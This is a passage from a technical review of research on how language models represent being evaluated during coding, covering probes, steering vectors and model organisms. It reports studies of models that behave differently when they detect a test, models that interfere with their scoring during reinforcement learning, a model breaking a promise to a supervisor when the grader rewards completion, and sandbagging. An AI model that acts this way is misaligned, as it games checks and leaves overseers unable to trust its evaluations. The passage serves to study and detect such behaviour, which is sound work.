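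The angles between coding directions provide a further check. Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score measures the cosine between directions computed in different conditions. The eight cells give four coding directions, one for each combination of scoring and tools, and six cosines between them. A probe can transfer even if these cosines aren't close to 1. In the sessions where Zeng and Wang's models worked out the rules, the probes generalized across words with 85.0% accuracy, although the parallelism score was only 0.495. Sampling noise also lowers the score, so a researcher should compare it with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, each made from half of one combination's prompts.

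## Do evaluation directions found outside coding work on coding tasks?

Applying an evaluation direction built from text without any code to coding tasks can also show whether a model represents evaluation the same way in coding as it does elsewhere. Coding episodes contain both descriptions of the context and cues in how a question looks. Such directions have worked on coding tasks when the prompt describes the context more or less openly. Outside coding, they have mostly failed to predict when a model infers from the look of a question that it is being tested.

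### What a transfer test rules out

Let u be a direction built without code. Suppose that the same coding tasks appear with and without scoring, and that the effects add as in the first section. The average scores along u then differ by

u·(b + c + e) − u·(b + c) = u·e.

The coding effect c is present in both groups and cancels, so if u separates them, it can't be because it detects code. This holds only when both groups involve coding. If scored coding tasks were compared with casual chats, the difference would be u·(c + e), and any overlap between u and c would look like successful transfer.

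Keeping code out of the training text also prevents the direction from capturing a cue that exists only in coding tasks, such as a list of unit tests in the prompt. If the direction still separated scored from unscored coding tasks, that would mean evaluation has something in common across coding and other text.

The evaluation direction may still track tone, formality or particular words. Seven of the 16 sentence pairs from Tim Hua and colleagues use a form of "test", "deploy" or "production", which are also common programming words. A bug report about failing tests or a production crash could shift the score even though nobody is evaluating the model.

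A direction can also pick up code from the model's own associations. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* examines a steering vector that contrasts an automated grader with a human grader. It reads the vector with the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. On the automated side, the top results include a lot of code formatting, words about computers and robots, and a few programming terms. A researcher should therefore also score ungraded coding tasks that mention tests and deployment in the programmer's sense, to see how much those words alone change the score.

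### Type hints as a sign of recognition

Hua and colleagues wrote the 16 pairs for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They are Deployed*, a 2025 paper in which they changed a model's coding behaviour with a direction unrelated to code. They needed a model that visibly behaves differently when it recognizes a test, so they trained a model organism from a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. It adds type hints to its Python code during evaluation and leaves them out in deployment. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds. They are easy to count and normally don't affect what a program does.

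The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described the type-hint habit and a fictional company, Wood Labs, that evaluates AI models. They then sampled answers to coding questions posed as evaluations, kept the answers with type hints, and fine-tuned the model on them.

The steering vector was built from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment, using the original model before either stage of training. Steering the trained model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints, even when the prompt mentioned Wood Labs.

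The vector came from a model that had not yet learned to link evaluation with type hints, so it could not contain that link. Most likely, it changed how the trained model represented its situation, which then triggered the behaviour learned in training. Steering towards deployment might instead make all of the model's writing more casual, including its code. The original model can serve as a control, because a pure effect on style should appear there too.

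Kroiz, Kocher and Hua (2025), in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, tested whether the effect depends on written reasoning. They gave the organism, after its first stage of training, coding questions with system and user prompts that ranged from explicit evaluation to explicit deployment. Even with reasoning off, the model generally used more type hints when the prompts suggested evaluation more strongly. Steering with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4 changed the rate of type hints in the expected direction with and without reasoning, so the vector does not work only by making the model write about being tested.

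The model sometimes reasoned even when told not to, so Kroiz and colleagues discarded 17% of the no-reasoning responses. Almost all of those came from prompts that also told the model to think about whether it was in evaluation or deployment. When they compared several versions of that instruction, they had to discard 60%. The results from prompts without that instruction are therefore more reliable.

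An indirect clue also worked less well than a plain statement in their tests. When the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs but the user's message described a deployment, the model often did not recognize an evaluation. Kroiz and colleagues attribute this to the missing second stage of training.

### Probes on coding responses

Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, provide the most direct test of transfer. They studied two organisms with the type-hint habit, one based on Nemotron and a smaller one based on Qwen3.5. They resampled parts of the model's reasoning until they detected no remarks about being tested. The Nemotron organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation-like contexts than in matched deployment-like ones. The gap was 65.3 points in the Qwen organism.

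They then applied linear probes trained only on non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment. On the coding responses that followed the cleaned reasoning, which no longer mentioned evaluation, the probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen.

Could the probes have been detecting the type hints? They had no type hints to learn from, but the hints might go with a formal style that the probes do detect. We can work out how much this could explain. A probe that responded only to type hints would rank an evaluation response above a deployment response whenever only the first had hints, and would have to guess when both or neither did. Its AUROC would be

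0.5 + (gap in type-hint rates) / 2.

| Organism | Gap in type hints | AUROC from type hints alone | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7.0 points | 0.535 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.3 points | 0.827 | 0.71 |

If the gaps hold for the responses that the probes scored, type hints cannot explain the Nemotron result but could explain all of the Qwen result. The Nemotron result is therefore the stronger evidence, although the Nemotron organism changes its behaviour much less than the Qwen one.

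Neither figure shows that a model can identify a test from the coding task alone. Each response follows a prompt that sets up an evaluation-like or deployment-like context, and activations at later tokens can carry information from that prompt. Training also made this information useful during coding, because the organism's use of type hints depends on it. An ordinary model might not retain the information once it starts writing code. Applying the same probes to the models before this training would show how much the training contributes.

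A direction built in such an organism could also mix recognizing an evaluation with deciding how to respond to it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits an evaluation direction into "context probes" for the situation and "behavior probes" for the choice of action. Steering with one context probe increased evaluation-like behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested. Probes trained on non-coding contrasts should mostly capture context, because the relevant action, adding type hints, occurs only in code.

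### A marker for recognized tests

The results from Donnelly and colleagues look much less favourable. Their model organism writes the symbol § when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. The best probe predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.661, and the contrastive directions performed near chance.

Even 0.661 may overstate how well the best probe works. When Donnelly and colleagues selected layers in the same way for 12 neutral directions, the 95th percentile at the same token was 0.692. The Jacobian Lens did somewhat better than the probes. The weight it gave to evaluation words relative to deployment words predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.717, but this was the best of 22 such readouts.

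None of the 16 data sets in the study is a coding benchmark, so we have to judge from tasks that share some features with coding. The table shows how often the organism wrote the symbol. In the "default" column, the system prompt only identified the model as a member of the fictional family that uses the symbol. In the last column, the prompt also stated that the model was undergoing a capability evaluation.

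| Data set | Task | Default | Evaluation stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| IFEval | Written instructions that a program can check | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| WildChat | Real users' requests | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Triggers | Harmful agent tasks, answered in one turn | 4.8% | 87.9% |
| SG-Bench (Safety) | Judging whether an AI's answer is safe | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks carried out with tools | 0.0% | 6.3% |
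| Agentic Misalignment | Dilemmas in a simulated company | 0.2% | 0.4% |

IFEval is perhaps the closest to an ordinary coding question, because the model writes something new and a program checks the result. Its default rate is 2.8%, lower than the rate for real users' requests, so automatic scoring alone evidently does not produce the symbol.

In the two agentic data sets, the organism rarely writes the symbol, even when the system prompt states that an evaluation is under way. We can't tell from these data whether the organism fails to recognize tests when it works as an agent, or whether it recognizes them and the trained habit of writing the symbol fails to carry over to this kind of task.

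The base model's behaviour is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Before training, 13.5% of Qwen's sampled responses on Agentic Misalignment mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing the model. The trained organism wrote the symbol on 0.2% of the same benchmark.

The organism's training did not cover tool use, and a comparison with Triggers suggests that this matters for AgentHarm. The Triggers prompts derive from AgentHarm, with edits that hint at an artificial environment, and the organism wrote the symbol on 87.9% of them when told about the evaluation. So the subject matter doesn't seem to stop the organism from writing the symbol, but several turns of tool use might.

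However, tool format cannot be the whole explanation. The rate was lowest on this version of Agentic Misalignment, in which the model read a scenario and some emails and wrote a single response without calling any tools. SG-Bench's safety judgements don't involve tools either. In Agentic Misalignment, the sentence about evaluation also came before the benchmark's own system prompt, which may have diluted its effect.

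A coding agent usually has both a long system prompt and tools. Before using this organism on coding episodes, researchers would have to extend its training to include them. They could then check that the symbol appears almost always when the prompt says the task is an evaluation, and almost never when the prompt says it is not. Without that check, we can conclude very little from the symbol's absence on a coding task.

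### Stated and inferred evaluation

Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from how the model learns that it is being evaluated. The contrastive pairs all state the context in words, and many of the coding prompts in the type-hint experiments do too, so a direction built from the pairs can respond to similar statements in those prompts. Donnelly and colleagues scored each system prompt separately, so any statement about evaluation was identical for all the prompts in a comparison. The direction had to predict which questions the model would treat as tests from something other than those statements.

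The organism's symbol mostly reflects exam-like wording. The organism wrote it 72.4% of the time when the base model had remarked that a prompt resembled a test question, compared with 16.5% otherwise. When the base model had remarked on the asker's intention to test it, the rate was only 10.6%, compared with 23.7% otherwise. Many of the contrastive pairs instead describe who is asking, such as a real user or an evaluator, so the direction and the symbol may measure different kinds of recognition.

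The steering results fit this explanation. Donnelly and colleagues also steered their model organism with the direction from Hua's pairs, which had a median AUROC of only 0.485 as a predictor.

| Data set | Unsteered | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
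| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% |

The same direction changed the symbol's rate considerably but failed to predict it. Adding the vector may act like a weak version of telling the model that it is being evaluated. Prediction is harder because the prompts the model treats as tests must already differ from the others along this direction when nobody has told the model whether it is being evaluated. Hua's steering result and Donnelly's probe result are therefore compatible. On the multiple-choice questions, steering also had a much weaker effect than stating that this was not an evaluation, which had nearly eliminated the symbol.

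Hua and colleagues' Wood Labs prompts are an intermediate case because the company's name is an indirect cue. Steering also worked on these prompts, which again shows that the direction can change behaviour, but not that it detects the cue.

Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. Montoya and colleagues scored the response, whereas Donnelly and colleagues got their best results from a token before the reasoning began. The models' training and the labels also differed. One experiment could settle much of this. A researcher would test one non-coding direction on one model, using the same coding questions in three versions: with a statement that the answer will be scored, with only indirect signs such as a "submit" command, and with neither. If the type of cue explains the difference, the direction should separate the first version from the third far better than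 it separates the second from the third.

Orthogonalizing against an evaluation direction found outside coding may remove only part of the evaluation effect in coding tasks. Suppose that the evaluation effect of size 2 in the running example consists of a stated part of size 1.2 and a perpendicular inferred part of size 1.6. The contrast, with components for coding, stated evaluation, inferred evaluation and agency, is then (1, 1.2, 1.6, 2). Removing a direction that captures only stated evaluation leaves (1, 0, 1.6, 2), which still contains 64% of the evaluation effect's squared length. A new probe trained on the same kind of statements would detect nothing, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the whole evaluation component was gone.

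Real coding episodes contain both explicit statements about evaluation and less direct cues. The system prompt that Golubev and colleagues used mentions the system that evaluates the agent's performance, and a direction built from statements may well detect that mention. Without that sentence, the prompt would still contain the "submit" command and the restrictions on the repository. Devbunova found that the usual probes follow benchmark format, and directions that do the same would probably not detect these remaining cues either.

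### Following evaluation through reinforcement learning on code

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) applied directions found outside coding to reinforcement learning on programming problems, the situation that matters most for a coding mode. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small models released before this kind of training became standard, so earlier reinforcement learning is less likely to have influenced the results. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In a second condition, the model could also get the reward by interfering with the scoring, although no prompt told it to.

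Both models learned to do this. At first their attempts mostly failed, and they went back to solving the problems. When honest solutions earned too little, they returned to interfering, and this time they succeeded. By the end of training, Phi did so on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on non-coding subjects for each of three concepts: evaluation awareness, deception, and taking illegitimate shortcuts. They computed each concept's direction as the difference in mean activations across 60 of its pairs, using layers at 60–75% of the model's depth, and kept the other 20 pairs for checking. Each direction ordered all 20 of these pairs correctly.

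They also recomputed the directions after training, and for every concept the new direction had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had been able to interfere with the scoring. Heidari and colleagues found similar stability in the later stages of Olmo 3's training. A researcher can therefore build an evaluation direction before reinforcement learning and still use it afterwards, at least for models and training like these. However, training could still change how strongly coding tasks activate a stable direction, as it did in Olmo 3.

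Wu and Tang looked for such a change by measuring the models' attempts along each direction throughout training. In the condition where interference was possible, the evaluation score rose moderately in Phi and stayed largely flat in Llama, even as Llama learned to interfere on most problems. The deception score rose a little in both. The shortcut score closely followed the rate of interference and separated attempts that interfered from the rest with an AUC of 97.0 out of 100. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 51 to 57.

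These controls make it unlikely that style in general explains the result. They don't rule out the content of the attempts as an explanation, because an attempt that interferes with the scoring contains text that an honest solution does not. Still, the result shows that a direction built entirely from non-coding sentences can be very informative about code.

Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent this behaviour mainly as taking a shortcut, and that awareness of the evaluator is secondary. The wording of the pairs weakens that conclusion. In all three shortcut examples they print, the positive sentence is about getting a high score, for instance by closing support tickets without fixing anything. The evaluation examples are about performing for an observer or being judged. The shortcut direction may therefore contain much of what a coding researcher would call awareness of scoring.

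The models could also represent evaluation even if the evaluation score stays flat. Every attempt was scored throughout training. If the models represented this equally strongly at every step, the evaluation component would be constant and the curve would be flat. Measuring the size of that component would require unscored coding tasks for comparison, and the training contained none.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader through behaviour

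Training could increase how much scoring affects a model's behaviour without changing how often the model recognizes that it is being scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect on behaviour without using activations. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

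Their method changes those beliefs and observes the model's code. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then solve coding tasks that don't mention any of this. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the result is

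gap = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In earlier attempts, when the documents described only one party's taste, models tended to treat the other parties as sharing it. A model that acted only on users' supposed preferences would then also have followed the grader's. Including the users' opposing preference solves this problem. Teaching the preferences through documents also helps because models sometimes recognized a preference stated in the prompt as a test and responded to that.

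Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They used three features of coding style, 14 coding evaluations, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. As training progressed, the average gap grew in every comparison that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in the other comparisons, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

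A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The results were similar on a task about falsifying reports, which suggests the change was not limited to programming.

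Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Another group had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These findings don't contradict Wu and Tang's nearly flat evaluation curve for Llama. The models differ greatly in size and training, and detecting a test is different from acting to satisfy the grader. Reinforcement learning could change how later layers use the evaluation direction without changing the direction itself or the typical activation along it. Comparing only the evaluation directions before and after training on code would then show no difference, even though the model's behaviour had become far more dependent on the grader.

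The behavioural method gave reliable results only after Højmark and colleagues extensively adjusted the documents and the fine-tuning, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents were ineffective. The trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

They also summarize activation evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In reinforcement-learning episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sample, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The contrastive directions mostly missed this inferred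 kind of recognition in Donnelly's organism. The summary does not separate coding episodes from others, so it does not show whether the signs are more common in coding.

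## Does changing one direction change only its own behaviour?

A probe can identify coding in every combination of scoring and tools by reading information that the model never uses. Researchers change the model's activations and measure its behaviour to find out what information it does use. If coding, evaluation and agency have separate directions, changing one direction should change the behaviour associated with it and have little effect on the behaviours associated with the other two.

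### Decoding and steering can come apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a single probe contained information the model did not use. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and took an existing probe for truth. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of fixed directions called features. They ranked 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

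Removing features that ranked high in both changed the answer to 13–27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Probes can give weight to directions that hardly affect later layers. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large downstream effects, steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A wide gap between two sets of prompts doesn't predict steering success either. Across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the size of the gap explained 0.2% of the variation.

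The reverse also happens: the evaluation directions that Donnelly and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues used for steering changed behaviour that they hardly predicted.

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, adding fixed directions did not correct the errors, but erasing the decodable information with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.

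### A three-by-three test

To test this, a researcher extracts a coding, an evaluation and an agentic direction from the same model, layer and token, preferably using the crossed prompts. The researcher then adds and ablates each direction in turn and measures three behaviours each time, which gives nine results for adding and nine for ablating. No published study appears to have done this for these three contexts.

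| Context | Behaviour | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Share of replies that contain a program | Requests that prose or code could answer, such as sorting a list of names, without tools |
| Evaluation | Share of reasoning that mentions a possible test | Everyday requests, without code or tools |
| Agentic | Share of replies that open a tool call | Travel or email questions where a tool is optional |

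These prompts suit steering, but testing ablation requires prompts where the context is present, such as real coding tasks for the coding direction. In both cases, the behaviour should start at a moderate rate so that it can rise or fall.

The behaviour used to measure each context should also be unrelated to the other two. Type hints would be a poor measure of the evaluation context, even though steering an evaluation direction changes them in the model organism that Kroiz and colleagues used. They are also a programming habit, so a coding direction might change them without affecting whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated.

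A researcher could add a second coding measure, such as the choice of programming language or library. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used activation directions to change this choice in three models, sometimes when the prompt asked for the opposite, in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. A Python-versus-C++ direction only separates two kinds of coding, but the share of programs written in Python is easy to measure.

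The token a direction is taken from also affects how strongly it steers the model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that strong steering vectors come from the point where a model is about to produce the behaviour, not simply from text that already contains it. If the agentic direction came from such a point and the coding direction came from the middle of a prompt, the agentic direction could look stronger for that reason alone.

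The effect of direction i on behaviour j is

effect = Y_j(with v_i added) − average Y_j(with a random vector of the same length added),

where Y_j is the rate of the behaviour. Dividing by the change that the context causes when it appears in the prompt puts all nine effects on one scale. In the running example, if each behaviour depends only on its own component, the results are:

| Vector added | Programs | Remarks about tests | Tool calls |
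|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, from crossed prompts: (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation: (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agentic: (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coding, from the usual contrast: (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting only programs would not distinguish the first row from the last. A coding direction is evidence of separation only if it makes the model write more programs without also making it call more tools on travel questions.

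In a small experiment, a side effect may be large even if it isn't statistically significant. The researcher should therefore set a limit on side effects in advance, such as a tenth of the context's natural effect, and conclude that the directions are separate only if the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. Each direction must also have its intended effect. If adding the evaluation direction doesn't change the model's remarks about tests, its lack of effect on coding is only weak evidence that the directions are separate.

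Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector switched tool calls on and off in non-coding tasks, which is one of the intended effects. The remaining step is to measure its effect on programming habits and remarks about tests.

### Random vectors and rival vectors

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change what the model does, so the effect of each direction needs to be compared with the effects of random vectors of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors and subtracts their effects on the same prompts.

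A single random vector can be a misleading control. A reader of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* tested one on Qwen3.6-27B in a scenario where the model could leak information. The model leaked it in 94% of runs with the vector subtracted and 48% with it added. gentic.news reports a similar problem in a replication of Anthropic's steering method, where control vectors had effects as large as those of the vectors designed for evaluation awareness.

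Comparing a direction with random vectors also can't show that its effect is specific to the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply the theory. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory.

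Asking for one ethical theory in the prompt raised its score relative to the other's by 0.75 to 1 point, but the vectors moved both scores together. At the highest strength in the main experiment, the scores under the two vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and between a twentieth and a third of the pairs of answers were identical word for word. Most of each vector represented a request to apply some ethical theory, and only 5–8% of its squared length distinguished one theory from the other. The same method separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the failure depends on which concepts are being separated.

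If the coding, evaluation and agentic vectors are all computed by contrast with casual chat, they could also share a component, such as the presence of a well-defined task. The best control for the coding vector is therefore an evaluation or agentic vector built with the same method, and the three-by-three test includes that comparison.

The reader's experiment on automated grading is an example of such a comparison. The reader suspected that the post's contrast between an automated and a human grader mixed who was grading with whether they graded for exact correctness or overall quality. The reader used four prompts, one for each combination of grader and criterion, to find a direction for the grader and another for the criterion, then removed the overlap between the two directions before steering.

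| Vector | Reward-hacking score, subtracted and added | Murder scenario, subtracted and added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 32 | 14% and 84% |
| Machine or human grader only | 8 and 30 | 32% and 74% |
| Correctness or quality only | 11 and 16 | 22% and 92% |
| Random | 17 and 14 | 54% and 36% |

Reward hacking depended mostly on who was grading. In the murder scenario, a simulation in which the model can kill someone, both parts had large effects, so this behaviour does not distinguish between them. The post also reports no significant difference in success rates between steering towards a machine and steering towards a human on 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, although some of its contrast pairs contained coding problems. Success on those tasks could stay the same even if the model's programming habits changed.

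### How common are side effects?

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind. It covers 67 behaviours in three models, including writing unit tests without being asked, making the smallest possible code change and using tools eagerly. Each direction was tried at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and another model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours. Only 47 to 52 directions per model reliably changed their own behaviour.

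Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards secure code raised the score for making unrequested suggestions by 0.92 points.

One pattern, elaborate versus terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Changing a coding direction could easily affect how elaborate answers are too, since programs often come with explanations and examples. The researcher should therefore record the length and detail of answers alongside the three main behaviours.

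Side effects also depended on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict these differences, and even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. All nine results are needed because testing how the coding direction affects tool calls doesn't show how an agentic direction affects coding.

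The effect on other behaviours also depends on how the vector is computed. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two methods of reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B had opposite effects on another kind. Since Noël found that different framings give quite different evaluation directions, researchers should repeat the steering test with several framings and at least two methods of computing the vector.

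### Evaluation and deliberate underperformance

In a June 2026 study, an independent researcher tested whether an evaluation direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct causes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model that recognized a test of dangerous abilities could sandbag to hide them. The researcher addressed Devbunova's criticism by matching formats. Each question appeared in both benchmark and natural format, and its evaluation and deployment versions differed only in a short phrase. The researcher computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between those versions.

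At layer 24, the direction's AUROC was about 0.99 on new questions with familiar framings but 0.635 on new framings. Random directions, prompt length and format alone gave about 0.64. Earlier layers did much better on new framings, with 0.910 at layer 8, 0.898 at layer 12 and 0.865 at layer 14. The usual test, which uses familiar framings, would have favoured a layer where the direction mostly tracked the wording. The author's rule, written before any steering, selected layer 12.

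The author then steered the model at nine strengths from −2 to 2 on 300 multiple-choice questions. The direction would count as a cause only if steering with it changed accuracy steadily in the expected way, by at least five percentage points, and by more than 24 random vectors of the same length did. Accuracy changed by 1.77 points, which the random vectors often matched (p = 0.20). Ablating the direction moved accuracy slightly towards its honest level, but too little to meet the criteria. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the wrong way and by no more than random vectors did.

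The author warns that the steering was weak. Even at the highest strength tested, it hardly changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts, and the text stayed coherent. The result therefore rules out a sizeable effect only within that range, and the author plans to try strengths of 3 and 4.

The study also doesn't report whether steering changed the model's recognition of a test, so the intended effect may have been missing too. And the model underperformed because of its prompt, so it may not have needed to recognize a test to do so.

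The direction didn't predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, either. Its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.55 across the layers tested. However, the labels were unreliable, since the two labelling methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions. One method compared the model's answers with its honest ones, and the other checked whether small random changes to the weights restored its accuracy.

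### Steering test awareness in reasoning models

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters: QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. Their probes detected reasoning that mentions a possible test with 92.7–95.4% accuracy. They then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the 800 rows of the model's feed-forward weights most aligned with it. These edits had large effects, but their sign and size depended on the model and task.

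On HarmBench, editing towards unawareness eliminated remarks about evaluation in all three models, and editing towards awareness raised the share of responses containing them from 7–23% to 19–64%.

Abdelnabi and Salem measured behaviour using 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a transcript. One task in each pair named a real institution, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

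| Model | Institution | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, increasing awareness raised compliance and reducing it lowered compliance. In Qwen3, reducing awareness roughly doubled compliance on real institutions, while increasing awareness had little effect.

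One explanation is that the direction mixes different beliefs about the test. Qwen3-32B complies more when a test appears to measure its ability than when it appears to probe its limits. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, inserting thoughts about the kind of test into its reasoning changed compliance as predicted in 10 of 11 cases. If Qwen3 mostly took prompts to be tests of its limits, suppressing that belief would make it comply more. Abdelnabi and Salem also note that different kinds of test awareness often occur together in the reasoning, sometimes in the same sentence.

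This experiment counted any non-empty tool call as compliance, so the edits may have changed how readily the models use tools rather than how readily they assist with harm. When Abdelnabi and Salem judged written answers to other harmful requests, they found no significant change in compliance. They suggest that long answers and partial compliance made those judgements unreliable, which is also plausible. Testing the edits on harmless requests with an optional tool would help decide between these explanations. Random edits of the same size would show whether Qwen3's response was specific to the direction, but the paper doesn't report any.

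### Recognizing a context and acting on it

An evaluation direction can also combine recognising a test with deciding how to respond to it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, therefore used separate probes for context and behaviour. Steering with a context probe changed the model's behaviour without a proportional rise in its remarks about tests, so these remarks are an incomplete measure of evaluation in the three-by-three test. Experiments that combined steering with ablation suggested that such remarks, once made, reinforce the change in behaviour.

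A coding direction could have the same two parts, one that represents whether a request is about software and another that leads the model to answer with a program. Steering could change the second without changing the first.

The paper also tried nine contrasts on Kimi-K2.5, the open-weight model that showed the most evaluation awareness in its survey. Four came from Anthropic's reports on Claude, and only one of those four, which contrasted fiction with reality, worked on Kimi. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic had used such pairs to reduce remarks about evaluation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Kimi, this contrast coupled evaluation awareness with harmfulness, plausibly because a fictional scenario may be a test but also has no real victims. A change in harmful behaviour after steering with this vector therefore can't be attributed to test awareness alone.

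A new contrast between nudging the model towards and away from evaluation awareness gave a direction that steered the model both ways and reduced harm at every strength. The paper suggests that this direction captures whether the model talks about being evaluated rather than harmfulness itself. However, harm could also have fallen both ways because steering disrupts the model in general, which could be tested with random vectors of the same length.

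### What a mixed result would mean

Suppose that adding the coding direction increases both programs and tool calls. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on tool calls is roughly

change in tool calls = g · v,

where g is the gradient, which describes how sensitive tool calls are to movement along each axis. Two different situations can give the same result. In these examples, the first axis is coding and the agentic direction is (0, 1).

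| | Coding direction | g for tool calls | Side effect | After removing the agentic component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared downstream computation | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the coding direction may also change agentic behaviour because the coding direction contains part of the agentic one. If so, removing that part eliminates the side effect. An overlap caused by unbalanced prompts would disappear if the coding direction were computed from crossed prompts, which vary the two contexts independently. If the overlap remains, the model probably represents the two contexts with overlapping directions.

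In the second case, the directions are already perpendicular, so orthogonalization can't help. Later layers use coding information when deciding whether to call a tool. The side effect may be a normal consequence of coding, because programming often involves running code. The researcher can check by putting the coding context in the prompt instead of adding the vector. If that raises tool calls by a similar amount, the vector is reproducing the model's usual behaviour.

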